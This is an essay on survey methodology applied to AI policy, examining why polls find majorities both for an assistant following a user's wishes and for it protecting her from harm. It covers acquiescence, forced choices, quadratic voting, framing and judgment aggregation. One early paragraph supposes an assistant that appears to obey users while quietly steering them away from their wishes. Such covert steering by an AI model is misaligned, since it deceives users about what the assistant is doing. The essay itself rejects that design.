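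For example, the assistant could follow the user's wishes when a possible loss is small or easy to reverse. If the loss is large, it could explain the danger and ask her to confirm. It might refuse only when the harm would be severe and permanent. The company can't use the two survey items to decide where to draw these lines. It would need to ask people about cases that differ in how much the user could lose and how well she understands the risk, and find where most people's answers change.

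A company could also be tempted to satisfy both majorities by hiding the conflict. Zaller and Feldman cite the political scientist V. O. Key, who found in 1961 that many Americans wanted both lower taxes and more social welfare. Key thought both wishes were real, but that together they pushed politicians toward taxes that voters wouldn't notice. An AI company could similarly build an assistant that appears to follow a user's wishes while quietly steering her away from them. Neither survey item would justify that, and a clear rule about when the assistant will refuse would at least let users know what to expect.

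### Can ambivalence explain anything?

The claim that people are ambivalent needs evidence besides their contradictory answers. Without it, the explanation is circular. "Ambivalence" could then be just a flattering name for inconsistency, and a company could use it to excuse any confused result. The theory does make other predictions that can be tested: ambivalent people will answer more slowly, respond more to framing, and give reasons for both sides when asked.

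There is some support for each prediction. Priester and Petty cite research showing that ambivalent people's attitudes come to mind more slowly. Some people in the 1987 pilot survey gave reasons for both sides, and they were more likely to change their answers. The psychologist Roger Tourangeau and his colleagues tested whether earlier questions influenced later answers. According to Zaller and Feldman, people who had mixed feelings about an issue they considered very important shifted by an average of 19 points, while others did not shift.

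Other evidence is less favorable. The theory says that Jenke and King's prompts should have made people's answers more consistent, but they changed people's choices without significantly increasing consistency. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, by Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, reports that past evidence is mixed on whether ambivalence makes opinions unstable. Their study of Florida voters' views on abortion suggests that the effect of ambivalence depends on how certain people are of their opinions.

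The effect may also be too small. Tourangeau's average shift of 19 points could not produce the 26-point gap in the assistant example even if the whole public were ambivalent. His largest shift, 36 points on defense spending, could produce it only if about 72% of the public were ambivalent. Naming a possible harm in the question itself may well have more influence than mentioning it in an earlier question. If it doesn't, ambivalence can explain only part of the gap.

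## The case that the question format is at fault

Some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads to them. If enough people do this, a survey can find majorities for two opposite statements even when the public is evenly divided and everyone else answers honestly. The contradiction would then come from the questionnaire, and a company that asked better questions would get one consistent result.

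Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, refer to more than a hundred studies that demonstrate this tendency, called acquiescence. Some people may agree to be polite and avoid friction. Others may assume that the researchers believe the statement, and defer to them as experts. Jon Krosnick, a co-author, offers another explanation, satisficing, which means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. People tend to look for reasons a statement might be true before looking for reasons it might be false, so someone taking a shortcut stops after the first step and agrees.

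Politeness can't be the whole explanation, because acquiescence also appears in online surveys, where there is no interviewer to offend.

### How far acquiescence can move a majority

Suppose a share *a* of the public agrees with anything, and everyone else answers honestly. Among the honest people, a share *p* holds the first of two opposite positions and the rest hold the second. Then

agreement with the first statement = *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*

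agreement with the second statement = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*).

The two lines add up to 1 + *a*, so the excess over 100% measures acquiescence. In the crime experiment the total was 116.4%, which makes *a* 16.4%. Removing the acquiescent respondents from both results leaves 43.2% who blame individuals and 40.4% who blame social conditions. Of those who remain, 51.7% blame individuals, which is so close to half that sampling error could easily reverse the result. Acquiescence alone could therefore have produced both majorities from a near tie.

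The model leaves out people who reject both statements, so 16.4% is a minimum. If 10% of the public disagreed with both because they blamed individuals and society equally, 26.4% would have to agree with anything. But acquiescence raises agreement with both statements by the same amount, whatever its size, so the statement blaming individuals would still lead by 2.8 points.

Acquiescence explains much less of the assistant example. The company asked for agreement with only one statement, so it can't measure *a* and has to borrow a figure. With the 16.4% from the crime experiment, the honest share who agree that the assistant should follow the user's wishes would be

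(68 − 16.4) / (100 − 16.4) = 61.7%.

This is still almost 20 points above the 42% who chose the user's wishes in the forced choice, so acquiescence at this level accounts for only about 6 points of the 26-point gap.

The same algebra works for any agree-disagree question. If *A* percent agree, a majority of the honest respondents agree as long as fewer than 2*A* − 100 percent of people would agree with anything. That limit is 14% for a result of 57%, and 36% for the company's 68%.

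### How common acquiescence is today

Recent estimates depend heavily on where the respondents come from. In December 2020, Seth Hill and Molly Roberts asked Americans whether claims about the 2016 election were true, giving some respondents a claim such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and others its opposite. In the model above, the share who accept a claim minus the share who reject its opposite is exactly *a*.

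Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, put the average gap in that survey at 14.7 points. When they repeated the experiment in August 2025, the gap was 11.7 points on the same online marketplace and 4.9 points on a panel with more reliable respondents. If only 4.9% of people agree with a statement whatever it says, excluding them would lower the company's 68% to 66%. But the experiment's questions were about facts, and many people were probably guessing, so these figures may not apply to opinions.

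Hill and Roberts also found large gaps on some questions about values. In their survey, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election they narrowly lose, but only 52% disagreed that candidates "need not" accept it. Some of this gap may come from people who misread the negative or had no opinion.

Careless or dishonest respondents can also mislead researchers about who acquiesces. Hill and Roberts originally reported more acquiescence among less educated people. Cruz and colleagues traced this to 14 respondents whose education the survey company had recorded as −3105. Without them, people who said they had postgraduate degrees acquiesced most. On the better panel, education made no difference, so Cruz and colleagues concluded that many of the supposed postgraduates were careless or lying. On the original marketplace, the false pattern remained even among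 people who passed every attention check.

The Pew Research Center studied such respondents in a November 2024 survey of 11,114 people, reported in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026). Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 7% answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon experiences. In an earlier Pew study, 8% of opt-in respondents did something similar, compared with 1% to 2% of people on randomly recruited panels.

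Pew tried three ways to remove these respondents. Dropping the 18% who claimed at least one practically impossible experience, such as the trip to the space station, cut habitual yes-saying from 7% to 1%. A commercial screening service cut it to 2% but would have turned away almost half the sample. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched voter records raised it to 12%. Many genuine respondents had refused to give their names, and some bogus ones gave details that matched a real voter.

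Much of the apparent acquiescence in cheap online polls may therefore come from people who barely read the questions. A company can reduce it by paying for a better sample, without changing the questionnaire.

### What agree-disagree scales miss

Another weakness of agree-disagree questions is that even careful respondents can give the same answer for different reasons. Saris and colleagues give the example of the statement "I am generally a happy person". Someone might disagree because she is unhappy, because she is neither happy nor unhappy, or because she is always happy and finds "generally" too weak.

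An item-specific question avoids this by asking about the quantity itself, such as how often the respondent feels happy, and offering answers that fit. Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in the European Social Survey. The same people answered questions in different formats, usually about an hour apart. This let the researchers estimate a question's reliability, the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error, and its validity, the share of the remaining variation that reflects the opinion rather than the format. The question's quality is the product of the two.

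These are the averages across 14 countries for a question about whether doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it:

| Version of the question | Reliability | Validity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do doctors discuss it? | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Agree or disagree that they usually discuss it | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Agree or disagree that they rarely discuss it | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

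In a second experiment, on people's jobs, quality was about 0.8 for item-specific questions and about 0.6 for statements that people rated from "not at all true" to "very true". The main exception was a question about whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients. Here the "usually" statement did better than the item-specific question, perhaps because patients can't know what doctors hide.

Acquiescence may explain the low validity of agree-disagree questions, but Saris and colleagues accept that other answering habits could cause it too. Quality measures how well a question separates people with different opinions, not whether the resulting percentages are accurate. Even so, the American National Election Studies have adopted item-specific wording, as Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence*.

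The company could ask how often an assistant should follow the user's wishes when it thinks the user is mistaken, with answers from "never" to "always". The 68% who agreed with the original statement may include many people who would answer "most of the time". Those people could choose protection in the forced choice without contradicting themselves.

Agree-disagree questions can also hide trade-offs when all the statements are worded in the same direction. Criminologists have long described the public as pragmatic because people who support harsh punishment often seem to support rehabilitation too. Pickett and Baker (2014), in *Pragmatic American*, tested whether this is partly because some people support whatever the survey proposes, and report evidence that it is. Researchers could make the same mistake with a survey that asks people to rate autonomy, safety, honesty and kindness one at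 a time.

### What forced choices get wrong

People can't agree with everything when they have to pick one of two answers, but the company still can't simply trust the forced choice. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the survey researcher McClendon that forced-choice formats "may substitute one type of response effect for another".

The most obvious danger is that a question poses a false dilemma. The Moral Machine appeared to show a preference for saving women because visitors couldn't ask the car to ignore gender. In the assistant example, respondents can't choose an assistant that warns the user and then does as she asks, though many might prefer that to both options.

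A forced choice also hides people who don't mind either way. Suppose 40% of the public want protection, 35% want the assistant to follow the user's wishes, and 25% have no preference. If 18 of those 25 percentage points go to protection because it sounds safer, the result will be 58% to 42%, the same as the company's. The majority for protection would then depend on people who don't care what the assistant does.

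The result also doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. The 58% might only slightly prefer protection, while the other 42% would stop using an assistant that overruled them.

The order of the options matters too. Pew asked whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay in the country legally, and 43% chose "should not be allowed" when it came first, compared with 34% when it came second. Mercer found an average effect of 7 points across 13 questions, and removing people who failed the trap questions reduced this to 3. Satisficing would explain this, since someone looking for an acceptable answer will often stop at the first one. A 9-point effect would not overturn the company's result. If 58% is the average of the two orders, support for protection would be 62.5% when it came first and 53.5% when it came second.

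Wording can also make one option more attractive in ways that are harder to measure. "Protecting the user from harm" is a goal almost everyone shares, but the phrase leaves out how the assistant would achieve it. If the company described the same two behaviors as "respecting an adult's decision about her own money" and "blocking her transaction", support for protection would probably fall. Neither version is neutral, and no formula shows which is closer to what people want.

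### Reversed statements and random order

The simplest remedy for acquiescence is to give half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. The researcher then averages the share who agree with the statement and the share who disagree with its opposite. In the model above, this gives

average − ½ = (1 − *a*)(*p* − ½).

Averaging spreads a one-sided error evenly over both sides, so the error can't reverse a majority, just as balanced random errors can't. For the crime experiment, the average is 51.4% blaming individuals. Randomizing the order of options in a forced choice works the same way, with *a* replaced by the share of people who always pick the first option.

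The method assumes that acquiescence is equally common for both statements, and it requires them to be true opposites. "An AI assistant should overrule the user" is not the opposite of "an AI assistant should follow the user's wishes", because an assistant could do neither by declining to help. Adding "not" to the original statement gives a more exact opposite, but some people will miss the word.

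Researchers can also show the two opposite statements side by side and ask which is closer to the respondent's view. Cruz and colleagues prefer this in most cases, and the American National Election Studies used a similar format in 2020 for beliefs about facts. This forced choice is between a statement and its opposite instead of between two values, so it removes the pull toward "agree" without introducing a competing value such as protection from harm.

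Correcting for acquiescence will probably change the results only modestly, because it doesn't name a real alternative. Kalton and Schuman found that naming one often matters more than balancing the question. After the correction, the company would still have one question that mentions harm and another that doesn't.

### Middle and "don't know" options

A "don't know" option shows how many people have no view, but it may not change which side leads. In a 1974 experiment that Schuman and Presser describe in their 1981 book, offering this option on a question about criminal courts raised "don't know" answers by 22 points but left the ratio between the other answers the same. If the same happened with the company's forced choice, protection would still lead, by 45% to 33%, but would no longer have a majority.

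Offering a "Not sure" option doesn't prevent acquiescence. Cruz and colleagues offered it to only some respondents on their better panel, and wording effects were strongest among those respondents. A company that ignored "Not sure" answers would also give more weight to the views of more educated people. In the 2020 survey, about 45% of people with a high school education or less answered "Not sure", compared with 32% of those who reported postgraduate degrees.

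Including or leaving out a middle option mainly changes how many people give mild answers. Tjuatja and colleagues summarize earlier research finding that human respondents tend to pick the answers nearest the middle, such as "increased somewhat", when a scale has no middle option. A company that left out the middle of its agree-disagree scale could therefore count neutral people as mild supporters. If a question offers both a middle answer and "don't know", people without a view tend to split between them, so neither figure alone shows how many there are.

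### Naming the cost

Another remedy is to keep the rating item but state the proposal's downside. Fathom's results suggest this works best when the downside is losing something people themselves value, such as American control over AI, and much less well when it affects other people.

For the company, the relevant downside of following the user's wishes is harm to the user. A useful item would state that harm concretely: "An AI assistant should carry out a transfer the user has asked for, even if it is likely to cost her most of her savings." The company would also need a reversed version, because this is still an agree-disagree item. But it describes the same conflict as the forced choice, so any remaining gap between the two results would be stronger evidence of a format effect.

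### Choosing between bundles

The company could also use a conjoint design, as the Moral Machine did. People would choose between two assistants that differ in how large a loss they allow, whether they warn the user first, and whether the user can undo the decision. The company could then estimate how much each feature matters, which a single forced choice can't show.

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) point out in *Who cares?* that these methods estimate a group's preferences, not each individual's. This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to find a majority. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer an assistant that gives warnings, but decide mostly on other features, so they pick the one with warnings 55% of the time. The other 40% hate warnings and pick that assistant only 5% of the time. The assistant with warnings would win 35% of choices, although most people prefer it.

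Answers to conjoint questions are also less stable than answers to ordinary survey questions, as Clayton and colleagues found.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting tries to measure how strongly each person feels. Respondents get a budget of credits and buy votes for or against several proposals. One vote on a proposal costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and *n* votes cost *n*². Each extra vote is therefore more expensive than the last, since the *n*th vote costs

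*n*² − (*n* − 1)² = 2*n* − 1.

This price discourages people from spending everything on one issue. Suppose someone cares twice as much about abortion as about the minimum wage. If every vote cost the same, she would do best to put all her votes on abortion. Under quadratic prices, she does best to buy votes on each issue until the next one isn't worth its cost, which gives her about twice as many votes on abortion. With 100 credits, she could spend 64 on eight votes on abortion and 16 on four votes on the minimum wage, leaving 20 for other issues.

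Cavaillé and colleagues tested the method with 3,551 Americans from a randomly recruited panel in October 2018. Everyone gave opinions on the same ten policies, including gun control, a border wall and a ban on abortion. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer using Likert items, Likert items followed by a question about how important the issue was to them personally, or quadratic voting with 100 credits.

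A good measure of intensity should predict who acts on an opinion when doing so takes money or effort, so the researchers then looked at what people did. Respondents could give part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration, and 40 of them won the prize. Four months later, some respondents could write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also cut or increase a gift to a stranger after learning which causes the stranger supported.

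| | Likert | Likert plus importance | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers in use | 7 | 23 | 15 |
| Link to behavior, compared with Likert | – | No statistically clear improvement on any of six measures | Clearly stronger for both donations, and at least twice as strong on the other four measures |
| Responses lost | 4% | 4% | 10% |

Likert items did reasonably well, because people who answered "strongly" were more likely to act. Their main weakness was that too many people gave the most extreme answer. Quadratic voting distinguished among these people in a way that matched their behavior. On the Likert scale, for example, almost everyone strongly supported equal pay for women and men, but the people who bought more votes for it were more likely to be women.

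Quadratic voting's advantage over adding an importance question is less certain. In the smaller follow-up survey, the researchers could not rule out that the two methods were equally good. Quadratic voting also needed a 90-second explanatory video, and more people dropped out. Two people who each buy three votes on an issue may not care about it equally, since one may have had fewer other issues to spend credits on.

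In their appendix, Cavaillé and colleagues conclude that the method might not be worth the effort if people answer sincerely. They expect it to help most when people exaggerate, for example out of loyalty to a party. The parties have no well-known positions on whether an AI assistant should overrule its user, so a company might gain less from the method than a pollster asking about abortion would.

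Quadratic voting also doesn't settle conflicts between values unless the ballot makes people choose between them. If user autonomy and protection from harm appear as separate proposals, someone can cast five votes for each and leave the company with the same contradiction. Adding up the votes can also let a minority win. If the 58% who prefer protection each cast one vote and the other 42% each cast two, following the user's wishes would win by 84 to 58. The company would have to decide whether strong feelings should count for more, which is not a question about survey methods.

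### Testing questions on language models

All these remedies cost money, so a company might test its questionnaire on language models instead of people. This would work only if wording, order and missing options affected models' answers the way they affect people's.

Tjuatja and colleagues ran an early test in 2024 on nine models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. They wrote 2,578 pairs of questions and collected 50 answers to each version. Some pairs changed a question in ways that affect people's answers, such as inviting agreement or reversing the order of the options. Others only added typos or scrambled letters, which generally don't affect people's answers.

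None of the models matched the human pattern for all five biases, and typos significantly changed the answers of every model. The largest version of Llama 2 came closest, but typos still affected its answers to questions for three of the five biases. Versions of Llama 2 trained on human feedback reacted less to leading wording and more to typos than the original versions did. Models that were good at reproducing the public's overall opinions weren't necessarily good at reproducing its biases. A company could therefore use a model that predicts past polls well and still get the wrong answer about whether a new question is leading.

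These models are long out of date, but newer research has found related problems. Didenko and colleagues asked twenty models to choose between two defensible actions in scenarios about cultural values. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same when the researchers changed the topic, the language or the role the model had to play, but scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale. Such scores may be good enough for comparing models but not for finding a majority, because a shift of 20 points can turn 60% into 40%.

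Didenko and colleagues also review other recent work. In one experiment, GPT-4 picked the option in the same position up to 92% of the time. A study of 43 models found a preference for whichever option was labeled "A", and after the researchers corrected for labels and order, the answers looked close to random. In another project, the values that models reported in a questionnaire barely correlated with those they showed when completing descriptions of situations. But one group found fairly consistent answers across multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

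Models can also be too consistent, as Jenke and King's simulated respondents were, so a question that confuses people could look clear in a simulation.

Better models may answer more like people do, but a company would still need human answers to check this for its own questions. Matching the results of well-known experiments would not be enough, because the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. A model can still help spot an ambiguous phrase or suggest an option the writers have missed. But the company has to put both versions of a question to people to find out whether the format decides the majority.

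## The case that the two questions ask different things

A person can give both answers in the assistant example without being careless, confused or torn. Someone might want an assistant to do what its user asks even when it disagrees, unless the user is about to come to harm. This person would agree with the company's statement and then choose protection, and both answers would follow from the same rule.

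A public of entirely consistent people could produce the company's results:

| What people want the assistant to do | Share | Statement about the user's wishes | Wishes or protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the user's wishes even if this harms her | 42% | Agree | Wishes |
| Follow the user's wishes unless this harms her | 26% | Agree | Protection |
| Overrule the user whenever it thinks she is mistaken | 32% | Do not agree | Protection |

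In this case, the overlap between the company's 68% and 58% is as small as possible. Suppose the people at each extreme prefer the rule with an exception to the opposite extreme. In head-to-head votes, that rule would beat unconditional obedience by 58% to 42% and routine overruling by 68% to 32%. Both of the company's majorities would then support the same rule, even though only 26% of people like it best.

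### Reasons and verdicts

The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) drew the distinction behind this reading. For Ross, a prima facie duty is a consideration that favors an act and would settle the matter if nothing counted against it. A duty all things considered is what someone should do given all such considerations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), prima facie duty is the most innovative element of his theory.

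In his 1930 book *The Right and the Good*, Ross imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He thought he should break it, but that the promise would still count for something, so he should also make it up to his friend. If a pollster asked whether people should keep their promises, a large majority would probably say yes. If the pollster then asked about Ross's case, a large majority would probably say he should break the promise. These answers wouldn't show that the public was confused about promises, because people can believe that promises should generally be kept and still think that preventing a serious accident matters more.

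Similarly, most people may accept that a user's wishes give the assistant a reason to act, and most may also think that protecting her from harm outweighs that reason. Ross denied that duties have a fixed order of importance, since an important promise can outweigh a small benefit to a stranger. So respondents who chose protection may not want it to take priority every time, and those who agreed with the statement didn't say how much the user's wishes should count.

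Most user mistakes do little harm, so the two questions can ask about different situations even though the company's statement describes a conflict with the words "even when it thinks the user is mistaken". An assistant might think its user has picked the wrong font for an invitation or the slower route to the airport. The forced choice covers only disagreements that involve a serious loss. If these are one in ten, someone who wants protection in all of them still wants the assistant to comply nine times out of ten.

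### What people would get instead

Two questions can also differ in the alternatives they offer. The AI Policy Institute tested this in its June 2026 poll (*AI Toplines*, 2026) with three forced choices about data centers, the large computer facilities that train and run AI systems. 57% of respondents preferred banning new data centers from their community, while 21% preferred allowing them with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative to a ban was data centers whose AI systems had to follow safety and other rules, only 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated centers. Respondents also preferred regulated centers to unregulated ones, by 73% to 6%.

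As with the poll's questions about banning more powerful AI, a single ranking explains the switch: regulated centers first, a ban second and unregulated centers last. Only 19% of voters need to hold this ranking. The table shows one set of consistent voters that would reproduce all three results to within a point:

| Ranking, from best to worst | Share | Ban or unregulated? | Ban or regulated? | Regulated or unregulated? |
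|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, regulated, unregulated | 32% | Ban | Ban | Regulated |
| Regulated, ban, unregulated | 19% | Ban | Regulated | Regulated |
| Regulated, unregulated, ban | 15% | Unregulated | Regulated | Regulated |
| Regulated best, unsure about the others | 7% | Unsure | Regulated | Regulated |
| Ban best, unsure about the others | 6% | Ban | Ban | Unsure |
| Unregulated, regulated, ban | 6% | Unregulated | Regulated | Unregulated |
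| Unsure about everything | 15% | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure |

Real voters may not have been this consistent, but the totals give no reason to think otherwise.

The evidence for regulated data centers is weaker than the AI Policy Institute suggested. Its press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), describes "majority support" for them, but support was 47%. The lead over a ban came almost entirely from Republicans, who preferred regulated centers by 54% to 29%. Democrats split evenly at 44% each, and independents were nearly tied. The regulated option also included job protections such as retraining, so some people may have switched for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

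When a question names no alternative, respondents have to imagine one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that 61% of 1,320 adults surveyed nationally opposed a data center near their home. This is close to the 57% who preferred a ban to unregulated centers, perhaps because people picture a center without special rules unless told otherwise. They may also be thinking about noise or electricity bills, which AI rules would not affect. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a polling memo for the advocacy group Climate Power, describes voters as much more receptive to centers that run on clean energy.

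People can read the same question and fill in its missing details differently. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. The two groups seem to have answered different questions. But people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention its social effects, so the interviews do not prove that what people were thinking about caused their answers.

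### What people learn from the wording

Two questions can also differ in what they suggest about the facts. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that researchers had been testing whether two descriptions are logically equivalent when they should have been testing whether they are information equivalent. "The glass is half full" and "the glass is half empty" are logically equivalent, because if one is true, so is the other. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from which one the speaker chooses.

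A speaker's choice of description is informative. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes an experiment in which participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of those with the mostly white die reported how often black came up, compared with 36% of those with the mostly black die. People tended to mention whichever color had come up more often than they expected.

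A listener can use this. Suppose you think each die is equally likely and hear that "black came up three out of six times". The probability that the speaker had the mostly white die is now

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 0.70.

You have learned something about the die that the words do not logically imply. A choice of words can also reveal an opinion. Participants who had read that a research team was impressive were more likely to describe its record by its successes than by its equally informative failure rate.

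This can account for some framing effects. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which people valued a basketball player more if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". Other participants guessed how a typical player performed, and guessed lower after reading the "made" wording than the "missed" wording. A third group saw the player's full record, without either framing, together with one of those guesses. Their valuations differed in a similar way depending on which guess they saw. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess, were much less affected by the wording.

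A survey respondent could make a similar inference about AI. If a company asks whether an assistant should protect users from harm, people might reasonably suppose that users often ask for harmful things and that the assistant can tell when they do. People who see the statement about the user's wishes would not have the same reason to suppose this. The two groups would then hold different beliefs about how assistants work, even if they shared the same values. This is only a possibility, since the basketball experiment was about a simple percentage and not a conflict between values.

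Even if respondents reasoned well, the company would not want to base a rule on their guesses about how often users face harm. It could give everyone the actual figures instead.

### Can the same act deserve two answers?

In *Frame It Again* (2020), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the stronger claim that people can rationally evaluate one outcome in two ways even if they know it is the same outcome. His examples include Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon would rather obey the goddess Artemis than fail his people, and would rather fail his people than murder his daughter. But he knows that obeying Artemis means killing his daughter.

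Bermúdez thinks each description draws attention to real reasons, and that someone facing a hard decision should consider it under both descriptions. A person might similarly approve of an assistant "keeping its word to the user" and disapprove of it "standing by while she is ruined", while knowing that both phrases describe the same transfer. McKenzie and colleagues are sympathetic to this view but note that much work is still needed to show that any particular framing effect comes from this kind of reasoning.

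They also offer a less dramatic argument, which is that a rational person need not have a preference between every pair of options. Suppose someone thinks one point of respect for users is worth between two and three points of safety, but has never settled on an exact figure. She compares three assistants:

| Assistant | Respect | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 7.5 |

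She should prefer A to B, because A's extra point of respect is worth at least two points of safety and B is only one point safer. But C is 2.5 points safer than A, which falls inside her range, so her values do not rank A against C. She could choose A in one survey and C in another without making a mistake in either.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rejected this kind of leniency. In their best-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people. Most participants preferred a program that would certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the problem said that 400 people would die under the first program and that the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die, most participants preferred the second. Because the programs are the same in both versions, Tversky and Kahneman held that people should choose the same one each time.

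Their position appeals to anyone writing rules. A user who loses her savings loses the same amount however a pollster describes the loss. If the description can legitimately change the verdict, then whoever writes the survey question can decide the rule.

Inconsistency can also leave people worse off by their own standards. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most took the sure gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second. Combined, those options give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. McKenzie and colleagues accept that combined choices can leave people worse off in this way, but doubt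 that people often face such carefully constructed pairs outside a laboratory.

Kahneman and Tversky also wrote that people who notice their conflicting answers wish they had been consistent, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Tversky supported this only with anecdotes. In two experiments from 1993 by the psychologist Deborah Frisch, 69% and 47% of those who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently said afterward that they should be answered the same way.

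In an unpublished experiment by McKenzie's team, 45% of participants rated ground beef differently when it was described as "85% lean" than when it was described as "15% fat". Only 15% of all participants changed a rating after seeing the descriptions side by side, and only 2% did so after reading arguments for and against treating the descriptions alike. The wording of the arguments may have mattered, and other researchers using a different approach got rather different results.

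Tversky and Kahneman's argument is strongest when a person sees both descriptions, knows they are equivalent and can learn nothing from the choice of words. It is much weaker when separate groups each see one description, as in most published polls, because one group may have information the other lacks.

### Consistent voters, inconsistent majorities

Majorities can conflict even when every voter is consistent and understands every question the same way. For example, three people could vote on three questions about the user who wants to put all her retirement savings into one stock: whether the assistant should respect her autonomy, whether it should prevent serious harm to her, and whether it should do both.

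| | Respect autonomy? | Prevent serious harm? | Do both in this case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ana thinks the decision belongs to the user and that preventing losses is not the assistant's job. Ben thinks the assistant must prevent the loss whatever the user wants. Carla accepts both duties and would have the assistant buy the stock with an automatic order to sell if the price falls sharply. Only Carla says yes to "do both", so each person's answers are consistent. Yet two of the three accept each duty, and two reject the combination.

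This is the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) introduces it with a court that must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. The court can vote on the two premises and deduce the verdict, or vote on the verdict directly, and the results can differ. Similarly, a company will tell the assistant to do both if it polls people about principles and deduces a rule, but not if it polls them about the case.

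List and Pettit also describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Two think the danger is serious, two think the equipment would work, and two think they could bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each point has majority support.

The effect can grow with the number of principles. If ten principles each have 90% support, a different tenth of the public might reject each one, so nobody would accept the whole list. If people's views on the principles were unrelated, about 35% would accept all ten (0.9^10).

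List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can avoid the problem completely if it lets people hold any consistent set of views, counts everyone equally and applies the same rule to every statement. But List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that majorities stay consistent if people can be lined up so that, for every statement, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. Ana, Carla and Ben could line up this way for the two duties, with Carla in the middle, but not for the combination as well, because only Carla accepts it and she would have an opponent on each side.

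The first table in this section shows the same pattern. Of the two parts of the rule with an exception, 68% of people accept one and 58% accept the other, but only 26% accept the whole rule. It would lose a yes-or-no vote, even though it would beat each of its two rivals in a direct vote. A company should be careful about dropping a compromise just because few people choose it as their favorite.

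Sometimes no option beats all its rivals. Suppose three other voters rank what the assistant could do:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Comply | Warn, then comply | Refuse |
| Eli | Warn, then comply | Refuse | Comply |
| Farah | Refuse | Comply | Warn, then comply |

Farah might rank warning last because she thinks warnings annoy users and mainly protect the company from blame. Dana and Farah prefer complying to warning, Dana and Eli prefer warning to refusing, and Eli and Farah prefer refusing to complying. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

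A company could get any result it liked from these voters by holding back its preferred option until the second vote. If it compared complying with warning and then put the winner against refusing, refusing would win. If it started with warning and refusing, complying would win.

*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) treats the discursive dilemma and other voting paradoxes within one framework. We can see the connection by turning the rankings into yes-or-no statements such as "complying is better than warning". Each of the three resulting statements has majority support, but no consistent person could accept all three.

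Cycles are probably uncommon in practice. If all six rankings of three options were equally common, a large public would produce a cycle about 9% of the time, and real opinions usually have more of a pattern. The data center results contain no cycle, since regulated centers beat both alternatives.

Even so, when majorities approve principles one at a time, there may be no one who accepts the whole list, as with the ten principles. It may even be impossible to accept the whole list consistently, as when a majority endorses two duties but rejects doing both. Someone who read such a list as a statement of what "the public" believes would be attributing to the public a point of view that nobody holds.

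This matters for AI because someone has to apply the list. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) points out that developers often leave this to a language model, which then supplies its own order of precedence and trade-offs. The public might have approved both "respect autonomy" and "prevent serious harm", but the model would decide which one prevails when they conflict over a user's savings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) sums up the open questions about such a constitution as "whose principles, which conflicts, and what tie-breakers?"

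### What would count against this reading

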